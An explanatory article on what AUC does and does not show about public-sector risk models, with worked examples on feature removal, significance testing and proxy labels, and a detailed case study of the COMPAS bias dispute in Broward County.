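# AUC and the cost of fairness in risk models: what is lost when features are removed, and what AUC does not show

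## How AUC is computed and what a difference in AUC means

A risk model is a formula, fitted to past records, that scores how likely an event is for each person. Courts use these scores to estimate the chance that a released defendant will be arrested again, and child welfare agencies use them to estimate the chance that a child will be placed in foster care. Hospitals use them to predict illness, and schools use them to identify students who may drop out. The formula's inputs, such as a person's age or past arrests, are called features.

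Some features seem unfair to use in a risk model, most obviously race, but also a person's use of public benefits or the neighbourhood they live in. Removing a feature usually makes the scores somewhat worse at predicting the event, and whoever decides whether to remove it wants to know how much worse. The loss is usually reported as a fall in AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, for example from 0.76 to 0.75. You can't tell whether that fall is large or trivial without knowing what AUC measures, and it isn't the share of people the model gets right.

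The curve comes from signal detection, the study of how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, worked out the statistics of the area for radiologists who wanted to compare imaging systems. Machine learning researchers began using AUC in the 1990s, and its use spread from there into government. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023), in *The Misuse of AUC*, found US agencies in criminal justice, child welfare and education using it to choose between models and then to defend their choice.

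### Scores, thresholds and the curve

Fitting a model requires a yes-or-no label for each person in the past data, such as whether police arrested them again within two years. People labeled yes are called positives, even when the event is a bad one, and everyone else is a negative. A group's base rate is its share of positives. The model produces only scores. To act on them, an agency picks a threshold and flags everyone who scores at or above it. A flag might lead to an investigation, a denied release or an extra tutor.

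Each person then falls into one of four groups. A flagged positive is a true positive, and a flagged negative is a false positive, or false alarm. An unflagged positive is a false negative, or miss, and an unflagged negative is a true negative. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives who are flagged, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives who are flagged.

The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR at each threshold. When the threshold is above everyone's score, both rates are zero. As the threshold falls, both rates rise, until everyone is flagged and both equal 1. Random scores give a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 beneath it. A perfect model gives a line that runs straight up the left side and then across the top, with an area of 1 beneath it.

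Ten people are enough to see all of this. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues give an example with five positives (+) and five negatives (-), whom two models, C and D, rank from lowest risk on the left to highest on the right:

Model C: `- - - + - + - + + +`

Model D: `- - - - + + + + - +`

To trace the curves, start at the right-hand end and flag one more person at a time.

| People flagged | C: TPR | C: FPR | C: correct out of 10 | D: TPR | D: FPR | D: correct out of 10 |
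|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 6 | 0.2 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 7 | 1 | 0.2 | 9 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.4 | 8 | 1 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.6 | 7 | 1 | 0.6 | 7 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.8 | 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

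Each positive moves the curve up by 0.2, and each negative moves it right by 0.2. The area under Model C's curve therefore consists of five columns, each 0.2 wide, with heights 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, for a total area of 0.88. Model D's columns have heights 0.2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for a total area of 0.84.

Counting pairs gives the same numbers. Pairing every positive with every negative makes 25 pairs. The positive has the higher score in 22 of them under Model C, or 0.88, and in 21 under Model D, or 0.84. The two methods must agree because each column of the area belongs to one negative, and the column's height is the share of positives who score above that person. The average height is therefore the share of all pairs in which the positive scores higher. So AUC is the chance that a random person with the event scores above a random person without it, with ties counted as half.

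Hanley and McNeil show that this holds for any distribution of scores. In their example, a reader rated 109 CT scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. That gives 2,958 pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan. The reader put the equivalent of 2,642 pairs in the right order, for an AUC of 0.893.

### Why the higher AUC can be the worse model

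Model C has the higher AUC, but it classifies at most 8 out of 10 people correctly at any threshold, while Model D can classify 9 correctly. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues report that developers typically pick a model by AUC and choose the threshold afterwards. A developer who did that here would end up with Model C, which makes twice as many mistakes as Model D when each uses its best threshold.

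Which model is better still depends on how many people the agency has staff to follow up. If it can follow up only three, C's top three are all positives, while D's are two positives and a false alarm. If it can follow up six, D's top six include all five positives and C's include four. The two curves cross, and AUC averages over the whole of each curve, including parts that no agency would use.

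Accuracy, the share of people classified correctly, treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. It is also nearly useless for rare events. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, by Provost and Fawcett, notes that when negatives outnumber positives by 999 to 1, a rule that never flags anyone is 99.9% accurate. AUC avoids this problem because it is built from two rates, one computed only among positives and the other only among negatives. This is a large part of why researchers came to prefer it.

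A more honest comparison puts a price on each kind of error. Write C_FN for the cost of a miss, C_FP for the cost of a false alarm, and n_pos and n_neg for the numbers of positives and negatives. The total cost of errors at a given threshold is

n_pos × C_FN × (1 − TPR) + n_neg × C_FP × FPR

(*The Misuse of AUC* prints this formula with the two counts swapped, which makes no difference in the ten-person example but a large one when the event is rare.) If false alarms and misses are weighted equally, D makes one error and C makes two at their best thresholds. Once a false alarm counts more than twice as much as a miss, C does better, because it can find three positives without flagging any negatives.

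The formula also shows where on a curve the threshold should sit. Lowering the threshold a little raises FPR, which costs n_neg × C_FP per unit, and raises TPR, which saves n_pos × C_FN per unit. On a smooth curve it pays to keep lowering until the two balance, and that happens where the slope of the curve equals

(n_neg × C_FP) / (n_pos × C_FN)

Provost and Fawcett give an example with five negatives for every positive. If both kinds of error cost the same, the right slope is 5, which is on the steep early part of the curve, where the model flags few cases. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, as it might in fraud detection, the right slope is 1/5, which is on the flat later part, where the model flags many. A feature might matter a great deal at one of these points and not at all at the other.

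Anyone who sets a threshold takes a position, even if unstated, on how bad false positives are compared with false negatives. Medical researchers include the same judgment in a measure called net benefit. AUC does not account for how bad each error is. Hanley and McNeil considered this an advantage because they wanted to judge a scanner separately from the decisions doctors would make with it. Researchers still dispute whether the problems with using AUC in public agencies come from the measure itself or from the people who rely on it.

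### Halving every score

AUC does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risk and actual frequency. In a calibrated model, about 60% of the people who score 0.6 go on to have the event, and likewise for every other score. Dividing every score by two keeps every pair of people in the same order, so AUC stays the same, but people with a 60% risk now have a score of 0.3.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues halve the scores of a model that sorts people into low, medium and high risk. The model's AUC is a perfect 1 both before and after. But because the cutoffs stay the same, some medium-risk people are now classed as low risk, and the high-risk people are classed as medium risk.

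Halving every score makes no difference to an agency that only works through a list from the top, and the agency could always halve its cutoffs too. It does matter when a manual fixes the cutoff, when a judge reads the score as a probability, or when someone sets a threshold by weighing misses against false alarms. Provost and Fawcett's rule is to flag a person when their risk times the weight given to a miss exceeds their chance of being a negative times the weight given to a false alarm. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule flags anyone whose risk is above 1 in 26, or about 4%. With halved scores, a person with a 6% risk is scored at 3% and isn't flagged.

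Comparing AUC within each group can miss unfairness when only one group's scores are off. If women's scores are halved and men's are left alone, a woman and a man with the same score will have quite different risks, a fault known as differential prediction. AUC within each group stays the same, so a developer who compares the two figures won't detect the fault. Agencies do make this comparison and treat similar AUCs as a sign that a tool is neutral. This is one reason researchers devised xAUC, a cross-group version that pairs positives from one group with negatives from another.

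### The feature-removal test

The standard way to price a feature has four steps.

1. Divide the records into a training set and a test set, and fit the full model on the training set.
2. Delete the feature, or the whole group of features at issue, and fit again from scratch on the same training set, with the same algorithm and the same tuning procedure.
3. Score the same test set with both models and compute an AUC for each.
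4. Subtract the AUC of the reduced model from the AUC of the full one, and put a paired confidence interval on the difference.

*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's importance as the predictive performance lost when the best possible model with all the features is replaced by the best possible model without that one. This loss can never be negative, because a model that has the feature can ignore it. Estimates from real data can still fall below zero through chance or overfitting.

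Measuring what is lost when a feature is removed requires refitting the model without it. Checking the feature's weight in the full model is quicker but measures something else. Suppose two features are near copies of each other, such as the number of past arrests and the number of past charges. The fitting procedure might put all the weight on arrests and none on charges, which would make charges look worthless even though they could replace arrests almost perfectly. After a refit, removing either feature alone barely lowers AUC, but removing both may lower it a lot. The loss from removing a feature therefore depends on which other features stay in the model, and Williamson and colleagues allow for this by letting the analyst test features in groups.

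How much a feature changes AUC also depends on how strong the rest of the model is. Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, note that a feature with a clear statistical link to the event may barely move AUC, especially when AUC is already high. Their simulations start from a feature that averages 0.7 standard deviations higher among positives than among negatives, which gives an AUC of about 0.69. With bell-shaped data like theirs, adding a second feature, unrelated to the first and with a gap of 0.5, raises AUC to about 0.73. If the first feature had a gap of 2 instead, AUC would start at 0.92, and the same addition would raise it by only about 0.006. Removing the second feature would therefore lower AUC by about 0.04 in the weaker model but by less than 0.01 in the stronger one, even though its link to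 the event is the same in both.

### What a fall of 0.01 amounts to

Suppose the test set has 100 positives and 900 negatives, and AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.75 when a feature is removed. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 positive-negative pairs, so the reduced model puts a net 900 more of them in the wrong order. For example, it might misorder 5,000 pairs that the full model ordered correctly and correctly order 4,100 that the full model got wrong.

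Among these 1,000 people, a 0.01 drop in AUC is a net loss of 900 correctly ranked pairs, which can come from one person or many. It does not mean that 1% more people, or ten, are misjudged. One positive who used to score above all 900 negatives and now scores below all of them would account for the whole drop. The drop would be the same if each of the 100 positives fell below nine more negatives. In the first case, the agency misses one more positive at nearly any threshold. In the second, it might miss several more, or none if the changes in ranking happen far from the threshold.

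The drop in AUC also doesn't show which group is affected. If the person who fell to the bottom belongs to a minority with only ten positives in the test set, that group's true positive rate at a fixed threshold drops by ten percentage points, and no other group's rate changes. If the person belongs to a majority with ninety positives, that group's rate drops by about one point. AUC falls by 0.01 in both cases, so telling them apart requires choosing a threshold and counting the errors in each group.

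### Is 0.01 distinguishable from zero?

Often it isn't. An AUC comes from a sample of people, and another sample would give a different one. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error, the typical size of that wobble. With θ for the AUC, it is

SE = √{[θ(1 − θ) + (n_pos − 1)(Q1 − θ²) + (n_neg − 1)(Q2 − θ²)] / (n_pos × n_neg)}

Here Q1 is the chance that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q2 is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. Good approximations are Q1 = θ/(2 − θ) and Q2 = 2θ²/(1 + θ). For the 109 CT scans, the standard error was 0.032. For 100 positives, 900 negatives and an AUC of 0.75, it is about 0.029, nearly three times the fall in question.

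If the two models were tested on separate samples, an AUC difference of 0.01 would be very hard to detect. Hanley and McNeil calculate that an 80% chance of telling an AUC of 0.825 from one of 0.90 requires 176 positives and 176 negatives for each model. By the same formula, telling 0.75 from 0.76 requires around 14,500 of each.

Testing both models on the same people gives a more precise estimate of the difference in AUC, because a lucky or unlucky draw of people pushes both AUCs the same way and mostly cancels out in the subtraction. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to use the correlation between the two AUCs to reduce the standard error of their difference. In the example with 100 positives, ignoring the correlation gives a standard error of about 0.041. If the correlation is 0.95, the standard error drops to 0.009, and the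 95% interval around a fall of 0.01 runs from slightly below zero to nearly 0.03. At 0.99, the standard error is 0.004 and the interval excludes zero. So when a developer with a modest test set reports "no significant loss" from dropping a feature, that is weak evidence either way about whether dropping it lowered the AUC.

The usual paired test for two AUCs, the DeLong test, assumes that the difference follows a bell curve. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* warns that the test's designers meant it for comparing two separate markers, and that using it to compare a model with the same model plus a feature has "serious validity problems". When the feature adds little or nothing, the differences instead pile up near zero with a long tail to the right. This is the situation in which someone hopes to show that removing the feature barely lowers AUC.

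Enserro and Miller recommend the percentile bootstrap instead. You randomly draw as many people as the test set contains, with replacement, recompute both AUCs and their difference, and repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval. In their simulations, when the bootstrap intervals were off, they were usually too wide, while the other methods they compared more often gave intervals that were too narrow.

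Another mistake is to treat cross-validation results as independent. In cross-validation, the analyst splits the data into, say, ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. The ten results aren't independent because their training data overlap. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, examined 210 studies in leading journals that compared models this way, and 204 of them used tests that assume independence. When they used the DeLong test this way on models of equal quality, it gave a false positive 21% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times raised that to 77%. A single held-out test set avoids the problem, though Zeng and colleagues caution that in small datasets the result can depend on which people happen to be in it.

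### Proxies and missing outcomes

Everything so far assumes that the data are reliable, but in the public sector the features, the labels and the list of people can all be misleading.

A proxy feature carries information about a protected trait without stating it directly. In a segregated city, for example, a home address is a fairly good indicator of race. If race is removed from a model that keeps the address, AUC may barely change. Race may have contributed little to the prediction, or the refitted model may now rely on the address instead, in which case people get much the same scores as before. The AUC difference is equally small in both cases, so a small difference does not show that the model is fairer. Removing the suspected proxies as well and comparing the results helps tell the two cases apart.

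A proxy label is a recorded outcome that stands in for the one people care about. Nobody has a record of all crimes, so criminal risk models learn from arrests. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that when a model is trained on a proxy label, removing a feature can improve its predictions of the real outcome. Suppose two people each have two past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other in a lightly policed one. The person from the lightly policed area probably committed more crimes to earn the same record, since police there catch fewer of them. So among people with equal records, living under heavy policing points to less criminal behaviour but more future arrests, because the police are still there. A model trained on arrests will therefore raise the score of the person from the heavily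 policed area, when a prediction of criminal behaviour should lower it.

Their rule is to leave out a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) restates the result that dropping such a feature reduces the average squared error in predicting the behaviour itself. The removal test would still show a loss, because the test set is also labelled with arrests. In such a case the reported "cost of fairness" is a fall in the model's ability to predict policing, while its predictions of crime have improved. However, nobody can check the sign of a correlation with an unrecorded outcome, so the argument rests on outside knowledge of how the police operate.

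Lastly, some outcomes are missing altogether. A defendant held in jail before trial cannot commit a new offence outside, and a report of neglect that a call screener dismisses never gets the investigation that might have confirmed it. Developers commonly fit and test models on the people whose outcomes are known, those whom a judge released or an agency investigated, so the AUC describes that selected group. If judges already detain most defendants with long records, the few they release are probably unusual in ways the data don't show, such as having a steady job or a persuasive lawyer. A long record may then look like a weak predictor among released defendants even if it is a strong one among all defendants, and the removal test will underestimate how much the feature contributes.

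## COMPAS in Broward County: similar AUC, different errors for Black and white defendants

In May 2016 ProPublica, an American nonprofit news organisation, reported that the commercial risk model COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing a new offence. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), answered that it predicted equally well for Black and white defendants. Both sides analysed the same records from Broward County, Florida, and their figures don't contradict each other.

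COMPAS uses more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history, but not race, so Northpointe couldn't answer the charge by removing race from the model. The dispute was about how the model's errors differed between Black and white defendants.

### ProPublica's count

Broward County uses COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release or detain people before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to obtain scores for all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. It then looked up each person's later record by name and date of birth. It counted a person as a positive if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

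COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted both medium and high as flagged, because Northpointe's own guide says supervision agencies take more interest in those two bands. For the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants with enough follow-up, the results were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
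| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of positives that the model misses, or 1 − TPR. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have had a low score.

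ProPublica also ran a regression that held age, sex, criminal history and later arrests constant, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. I put less weight on this result than on the table.

ProPublica had only a few of the factors COMPAS uses, so the remaining gap could come from any of those it lacked. The result also depends on how the regression handles age, which was the strongest predictor of a high score.

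### Northpointe's answer

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias on two grounds. The first, which the company calls accuracy equity, is that AUC is about the same within each race. The second, which it calls predictive parity, is that flagged people of each race are about equally likely to have the event. The last row of the table shows this likelihood, the positive predictive value (PPV).

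ProPublica's own figures support both claims. The PPV is 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. To measure ranking, the reporters used concordance, which is similar to AUC but also accounts for how soon each arrest came. They got 62.3% for Black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants. An earlier Northpointe study had found 67% and 69%.

Calculating AUC from the table gives a similar result. If "low" and "flagged" are the only two scores, AUC is the average of the true positive rate (TPR) and 1 − FPR, because ties count as half. This average is 0.64 for both groups. Despite the equal AUCs, the same threshold puts the groups at very different points on their ROC curves. The FPR is 0.45 and the TPR is 0.72 for Black defendants, compared with 0.23 and 0.52 for white defendants.

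Northpointe objected that ProPublica had set the threshold too low by flagging defendants with medium scores. ProPublica replied in *Technical Response to Northpointe* that flagging only those with high scores made the disparity worse. With that threshold, it found that among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be flagged. ProPublica also complained that Northpointe's smoothed ROC curves hid differences between the races at particular scores.

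In one of its replies, ProPublica wrongly concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score. It based this on the likelihood ratio, TPR divided by FPR, which it calculated as 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. But in its own table, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. The ratio measures how much a higher score multiplies the odds of a new arrest. White defendants start from lower odds, so their risk is slightly lower even after the larger multiplication.

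### Why both findings hold

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the two findings are linked by arithmetic. The link takes three steps to derive.

1. The model flags n_neg × FPR negatives and n_pos × (1 − FNR) positives.
2. Among flagged people, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV negatives for each positive. So n_neg × FPR = n_pos × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. Divide both sides by n_neg. With p for the base rate, n_pos/n_neg equals p/(1 − p), which gives

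FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a model has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in two groups of 1,000 people, one with a base rate of 50% and the other 40%. In the first group, it flags 300 of the 500 positives, and a PPV of 60% means it also flags 200 of the 500 negatives, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, it flags 240 of the 400 positives and 160 of the 600 negatives, a false positive rate of 27%.

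The same model is applied to both groups, and only the people differ. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when base rates differ between groups, a tool with equal PPVs cannot also have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, unless it makes no false positives. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, whom Chouldechova cites, separately proved that a similar conflict holds for average scores, without any threshold.

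In Broward County, the false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The identity splits this ratio into three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the higher true positive rate among Black defendants, and 0.85 from their slightly higher PPV, which lowers the ratio. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for much of the gap, but not all.

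A court can equalize the false positive rates, but under the identity either the PPVs or the false negative rates must then differ. Chouldechova considers keeping the PPVs equal and lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate for Black defendants would then rise from 28% to about 70%. Alternatively, a court could use different thresholds by race and let the PPVs differ. If both groups had the overall false positive rate of 32% and false negative rate of 37%, the PPVs would be about 67% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants. Chouldechova thinks this approach may be preferable in at least some cases. The drawback is that a flag would indicate a lower risk for a white defendant than for a Black one.

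How much this matters depends on the consequences of a flag. If flagged defendants got 12 months in prison and everyone else got none, Black defendants with no later arrest would serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants with no later arrest. Longer criminal records don't fully explain the gap. Chouldechova found that, among defendants with no later arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior record and the seriousness of the charge.

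### Ranking across groups: xAUC

False positive rates depend on the threshold, but a judge might use the whole range of scores. xAUC measures the disparity without a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive from one group scores above a random negative from the other, so each pair of groups has two xAUCs, one in each direction.

Suppose Group A has negatives with scores of 1 and 2 and positives with scores of 3 and 4. Group B has negatives at 5 and 6 and positives at 7 and 8. Within each group, every positive outranks every negative, so both AUCs are 1. But the xAUC comparing A's positives with B's negatives is 0, because A's positives always score lower, and the xAUC comparing B's positives with A's negatives is 1. Pooling everyone gives 16 positive-negative pairs, 12 of them in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. A threshold of 5 flags everyone in B, including the two negatives,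 and no one in A, not even the two positives.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduced the measure and tried it on the Broward data. They didn't use the COMPAS scores themselves. Instead they fitted a logistic regression to the defendants' records, using 70% of the data for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this over 50 random splits. Their results, with standard errors, were:

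| Comparison | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Black positive against Black negative | 0.737 (± 0.011) |
| White positive against white negative | 0.701 (± 0.018) |
| Black positive against white negative | 0.813 (± 0.018) |
| White positive against Black negative | 0.604 (± 0.023) |

The model's AUC is slightly higher for Black defendants. But when it compares a white defendant who reoffended with a Black defendant who didn't, it gives the reoffender the higher risk only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is more accurate when the reoffender is Black and the non-reoffender is white. An algorithm designed to optimise ranking produced nearly the same gap, with 0.827 for a Black reoffender and a white non-reoffender, and 0.599 for the reverse. The actual COMPAS labels also show a gap. If low and flagged are treated as two scores, ProPublica's table gives 0.74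 and 0.54 for the same comparisons.

Kallus and Zhou also calculated the AUC for each group's reoffenders against all non-reoffenders, and for each group's non-reoffenders against all reoffenders. The racial gap was larger for reoffenders (0.766 for Black defendants and 0.641 for white defendants) than for non-reoffenders (0.698 and 0.781). They interpreted this to mean that the model scored white reoffenders' risk too low.

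However, an xAUC gap does not by itself mean that the scores are wrong. Take two groups of 100 people and a model with only two scores:

| | Group P: event | Group P: no event | Group Q: event | Group Q: no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.7 | 42 | 18 | 21 | 9 |
| Score 0.3 | 12 | 28 | 21 | 49 |

In both groups, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 have the event, and 30% of people with a score of 0.3 do, so the model is perfectly calibrated. The AUCs are 0.69 and 0.67. Counting ties as half, positives from P score higher than negatives from Q 81% of the time, while positives from Q score higher than negatives from P only 55% of the time. This is close to the pattern in Broward County, and it comes entirely from P having more high-risk people.

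In the example with Groups A and B, the scores are at fault, since subtracting 4 from everyone's score in B would let a single threshold sort all eight people correctly. xAUC can't tell these two situations apart, so it needs to be paired with a calibration check. COMPAS mostly passes that check in the Broward data. Among defendants with a score of 7, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants had a new arrest. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that treating an xAUC gap as unfair when base rates differ assumes that random innocent people from each group should face similar risks of misranking.

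Kallus and Zhou also calculated how much the pooled AUC would fall if the gap were narrowed. They adjusted one group's scores with a curve that preserves the order within that group, chosen to bring the two xAUCs close together, at 0.724 and 0.716. The pooled AUC fell from 0.743 to 0.730. But the adjustment also means that the same score no longer corresponds to the same risk in both groups, and the small drop of 0.013 does not measure this. Kallus and Zhou present the exercise as an illustration and doubt that such adjustments suit scores meant to inform a human decision.

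### The price in crime and in jail

A court cares less about AUC than about who goes to jail and what defendants do after release. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated both in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, using 3,377 Black and white defendants from the Broward data. They predicted arrest for a violent crime within two years. Without race, their model had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS, and adding race did not raise the AUC.

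They then compared four rules for using these scores, each of which detains 30% of defendants, the share whom COMPAS rates medium or high. One rule applies a single threshold to everyone. The others detain as many future violent offenders as possible while meeting a fairness constraint:

- **Statistical parity:** the same share of each race is in detention.
- **Predictive equality:** the false positive rate is the same for each race.
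- **Conditional statistical parity:** the share in detention is the same for each race among people with a similar number of prior convictions.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the single threshold prevents the most violent crime for a given number of detentions, and that the best way to meet each of the first two constraints is a separate threshold for each race. The third can require thresholds that also vary with prior convictions. These are their averages over 100 random splits of the data:

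| Constraint | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold, however, detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants not later arrested for a violent crime, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

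Suppose each rule detains 300 of 1,000 defendants. Under predictive equality, 42 of the 300 are people whom the single threshold would release, and 42 riskier people are released instead. About 16% of ProPublica's sample for violent crime had a violent arrest within two years. At that rate and an AUC of 0.75, the single threshold would detain very roughly 60% of the future arrestees and release around 65. A 7% increase would then mean four or five more violent arrests over two years, and a 9% increase about six.

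None of this cost appears in AUC. All four rules use the same scores, so the AUC difference between them is zero.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that American courts would probably apply their strictest standard of review to race-specific thresholds, because a Black defendant could go free while an equally risky white defendant stayed in jail. They also suggest reducing the harm by gathering better data, detaining fewer people of every race, or replacing jail with supervision so that mistakes do less damage.

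### Is detention worth it?

The study assumes the 30% detention rate. In its framework, the best unconstrained rule is to detain anyone whose risk is at least c, where c is the harm of detaining a person divided by the harm of the crime that detention would prevent, a ratio the study doesn't estimate.

Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, tried to measure this trade-off with a survey. They asked people to imagine being both a detainee and a crime victim, and to say, for example, how much time in jail would be as bad as a burglary. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. The answers were very consistent across race, gender and class, and similar among people with personal experience of jail or crime.

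If a month in jail is as bad as an aggravated assault, then c is 1, and jailing someone for a month to prevent an assault makes sense only if they would otherwise be certain to commit it. The probabilities that risk models predict are far lower. Stevenson and Mayson cite a validation study in which the highest-risk COMPAS group had a 2.5% chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one violent arrest, and by the median answer, that jail time does as much harm as 40 aggravated assaults.

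Some of those 40 would commit violent crimes without being arrested, so the true risk is higher than the recorded risk. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police clear 46% of violent crimes. Even if the true risk were double the recorded risk, it would still take 20 people.

This also changes the cost of fairness. When c is 1 or more, the best rule is to release everyone, which automatically satisfies all three fairness constraints. In the Broward estimates, fairness and safety conflict only after someone has decided that detaining a large share of defendants is worthwhile.

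The survey has limits. Respondents answered hypothetical questions about experiences that most of them haven't had, and the median doesn't show that some would choose jail over an assault. The method also leaves out fear in the community and the cost of running jails, though Stevenson and Mayson expect such omissions on both sides of the comparison. The most serious objection is that a detainee's suffering should count for less than a victim's, because the detainee probably did something wrong. Stevenson and Mayson admit that this intuition is strong, but they argue that it conflicts with the presumption of innocence. The detainee's suffering would also have to count for far less: at a 2.5% risk, a month in jail is worth it only if that suffering counts for one-fortieth as much as the victim's.

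### Arrests are not crimes

All the Broward figures treat a new arrest as a new offence. Bao, Zhou and colleagues argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that this makes the dataset unfit for its most common research use, as a standard test for fairness algorithms. Arrest is a proxy for offending, and uneven policing can distort it more for one race than for another. It can also distort the past arrests that feed into the scores.

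A rough calculation shows how much this could change the results. The recorded base rates are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose police arrested every Black defendant who reoffended but missed 23% of the white defendants who did. The true base rates would then be equal. If the missed offenders had scored like other white reoffenders, the true PPV for white defendants would be 77%, not 59%, while the PPV for Black defendants would still be 63%. The white false positive rate would fall from 23% to 16%. Northpointe's claim of predictive parity would fail, and ProPublica's disparity would be larger than it reported. If police instead missed Black reoffenders more often, the correction would go in the opposite direction, and the arrest records can't show which case is closer to the truth.

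Corbett-Davies and colleagues had already offered a partial reply: look only at violent crime, where police have less discretion. They cite research by Skeem and Lowenkamp in which the racial makeup of people arrested for violent offences matched both victims' reports and offenders' self-reports. Bao and colleagues respond with later work by Fogliato and colleagues, who found that arrest rates for violent crime still vary with race. Arrests for violent crime are probably a better label than arrests for any crime, but they are not a record of who committed violence.

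This objection doesn't affect Chouldechova's identity, because the identity holds for any yes-or-no label. But it is uncertain whether the true base rates differ, and by how much. If they were equal, a model could in principle have both equal PPVs and equal error rates.

The dataset also has more ordinary faults. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important error in the two-year files that most researchers use. Bao and colleagues note that the follow-up period differs between people with and without a new arrest, and that the two-year window runs past the end of many cases, although pretrial detention can only prevent crimes before the case ends. If the files keep people who were rearrested early but drop others followed for just as short a time, the base rates are too high. That would inflate the PPVs but affect the false positive and false negative rates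 less, since each of those rates is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

Bao and colleagues accept the use of criminal justice data, but recommend that researchers work with people who know how a particular court operates, document each dataset's faults, and test whether a fairness method still works when its assumptions are slightly wrong. They also stress that judges often depart from a model's recommendations, so fair scores don't guarantee fair decisions. It is more useful to compare what happens to defendants with and without the tool, but ProPublica's data doesn't allow this because everyone in it had a COMPAS score.

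## Experiments that remove race, its proxies or contested features from bail and lending models

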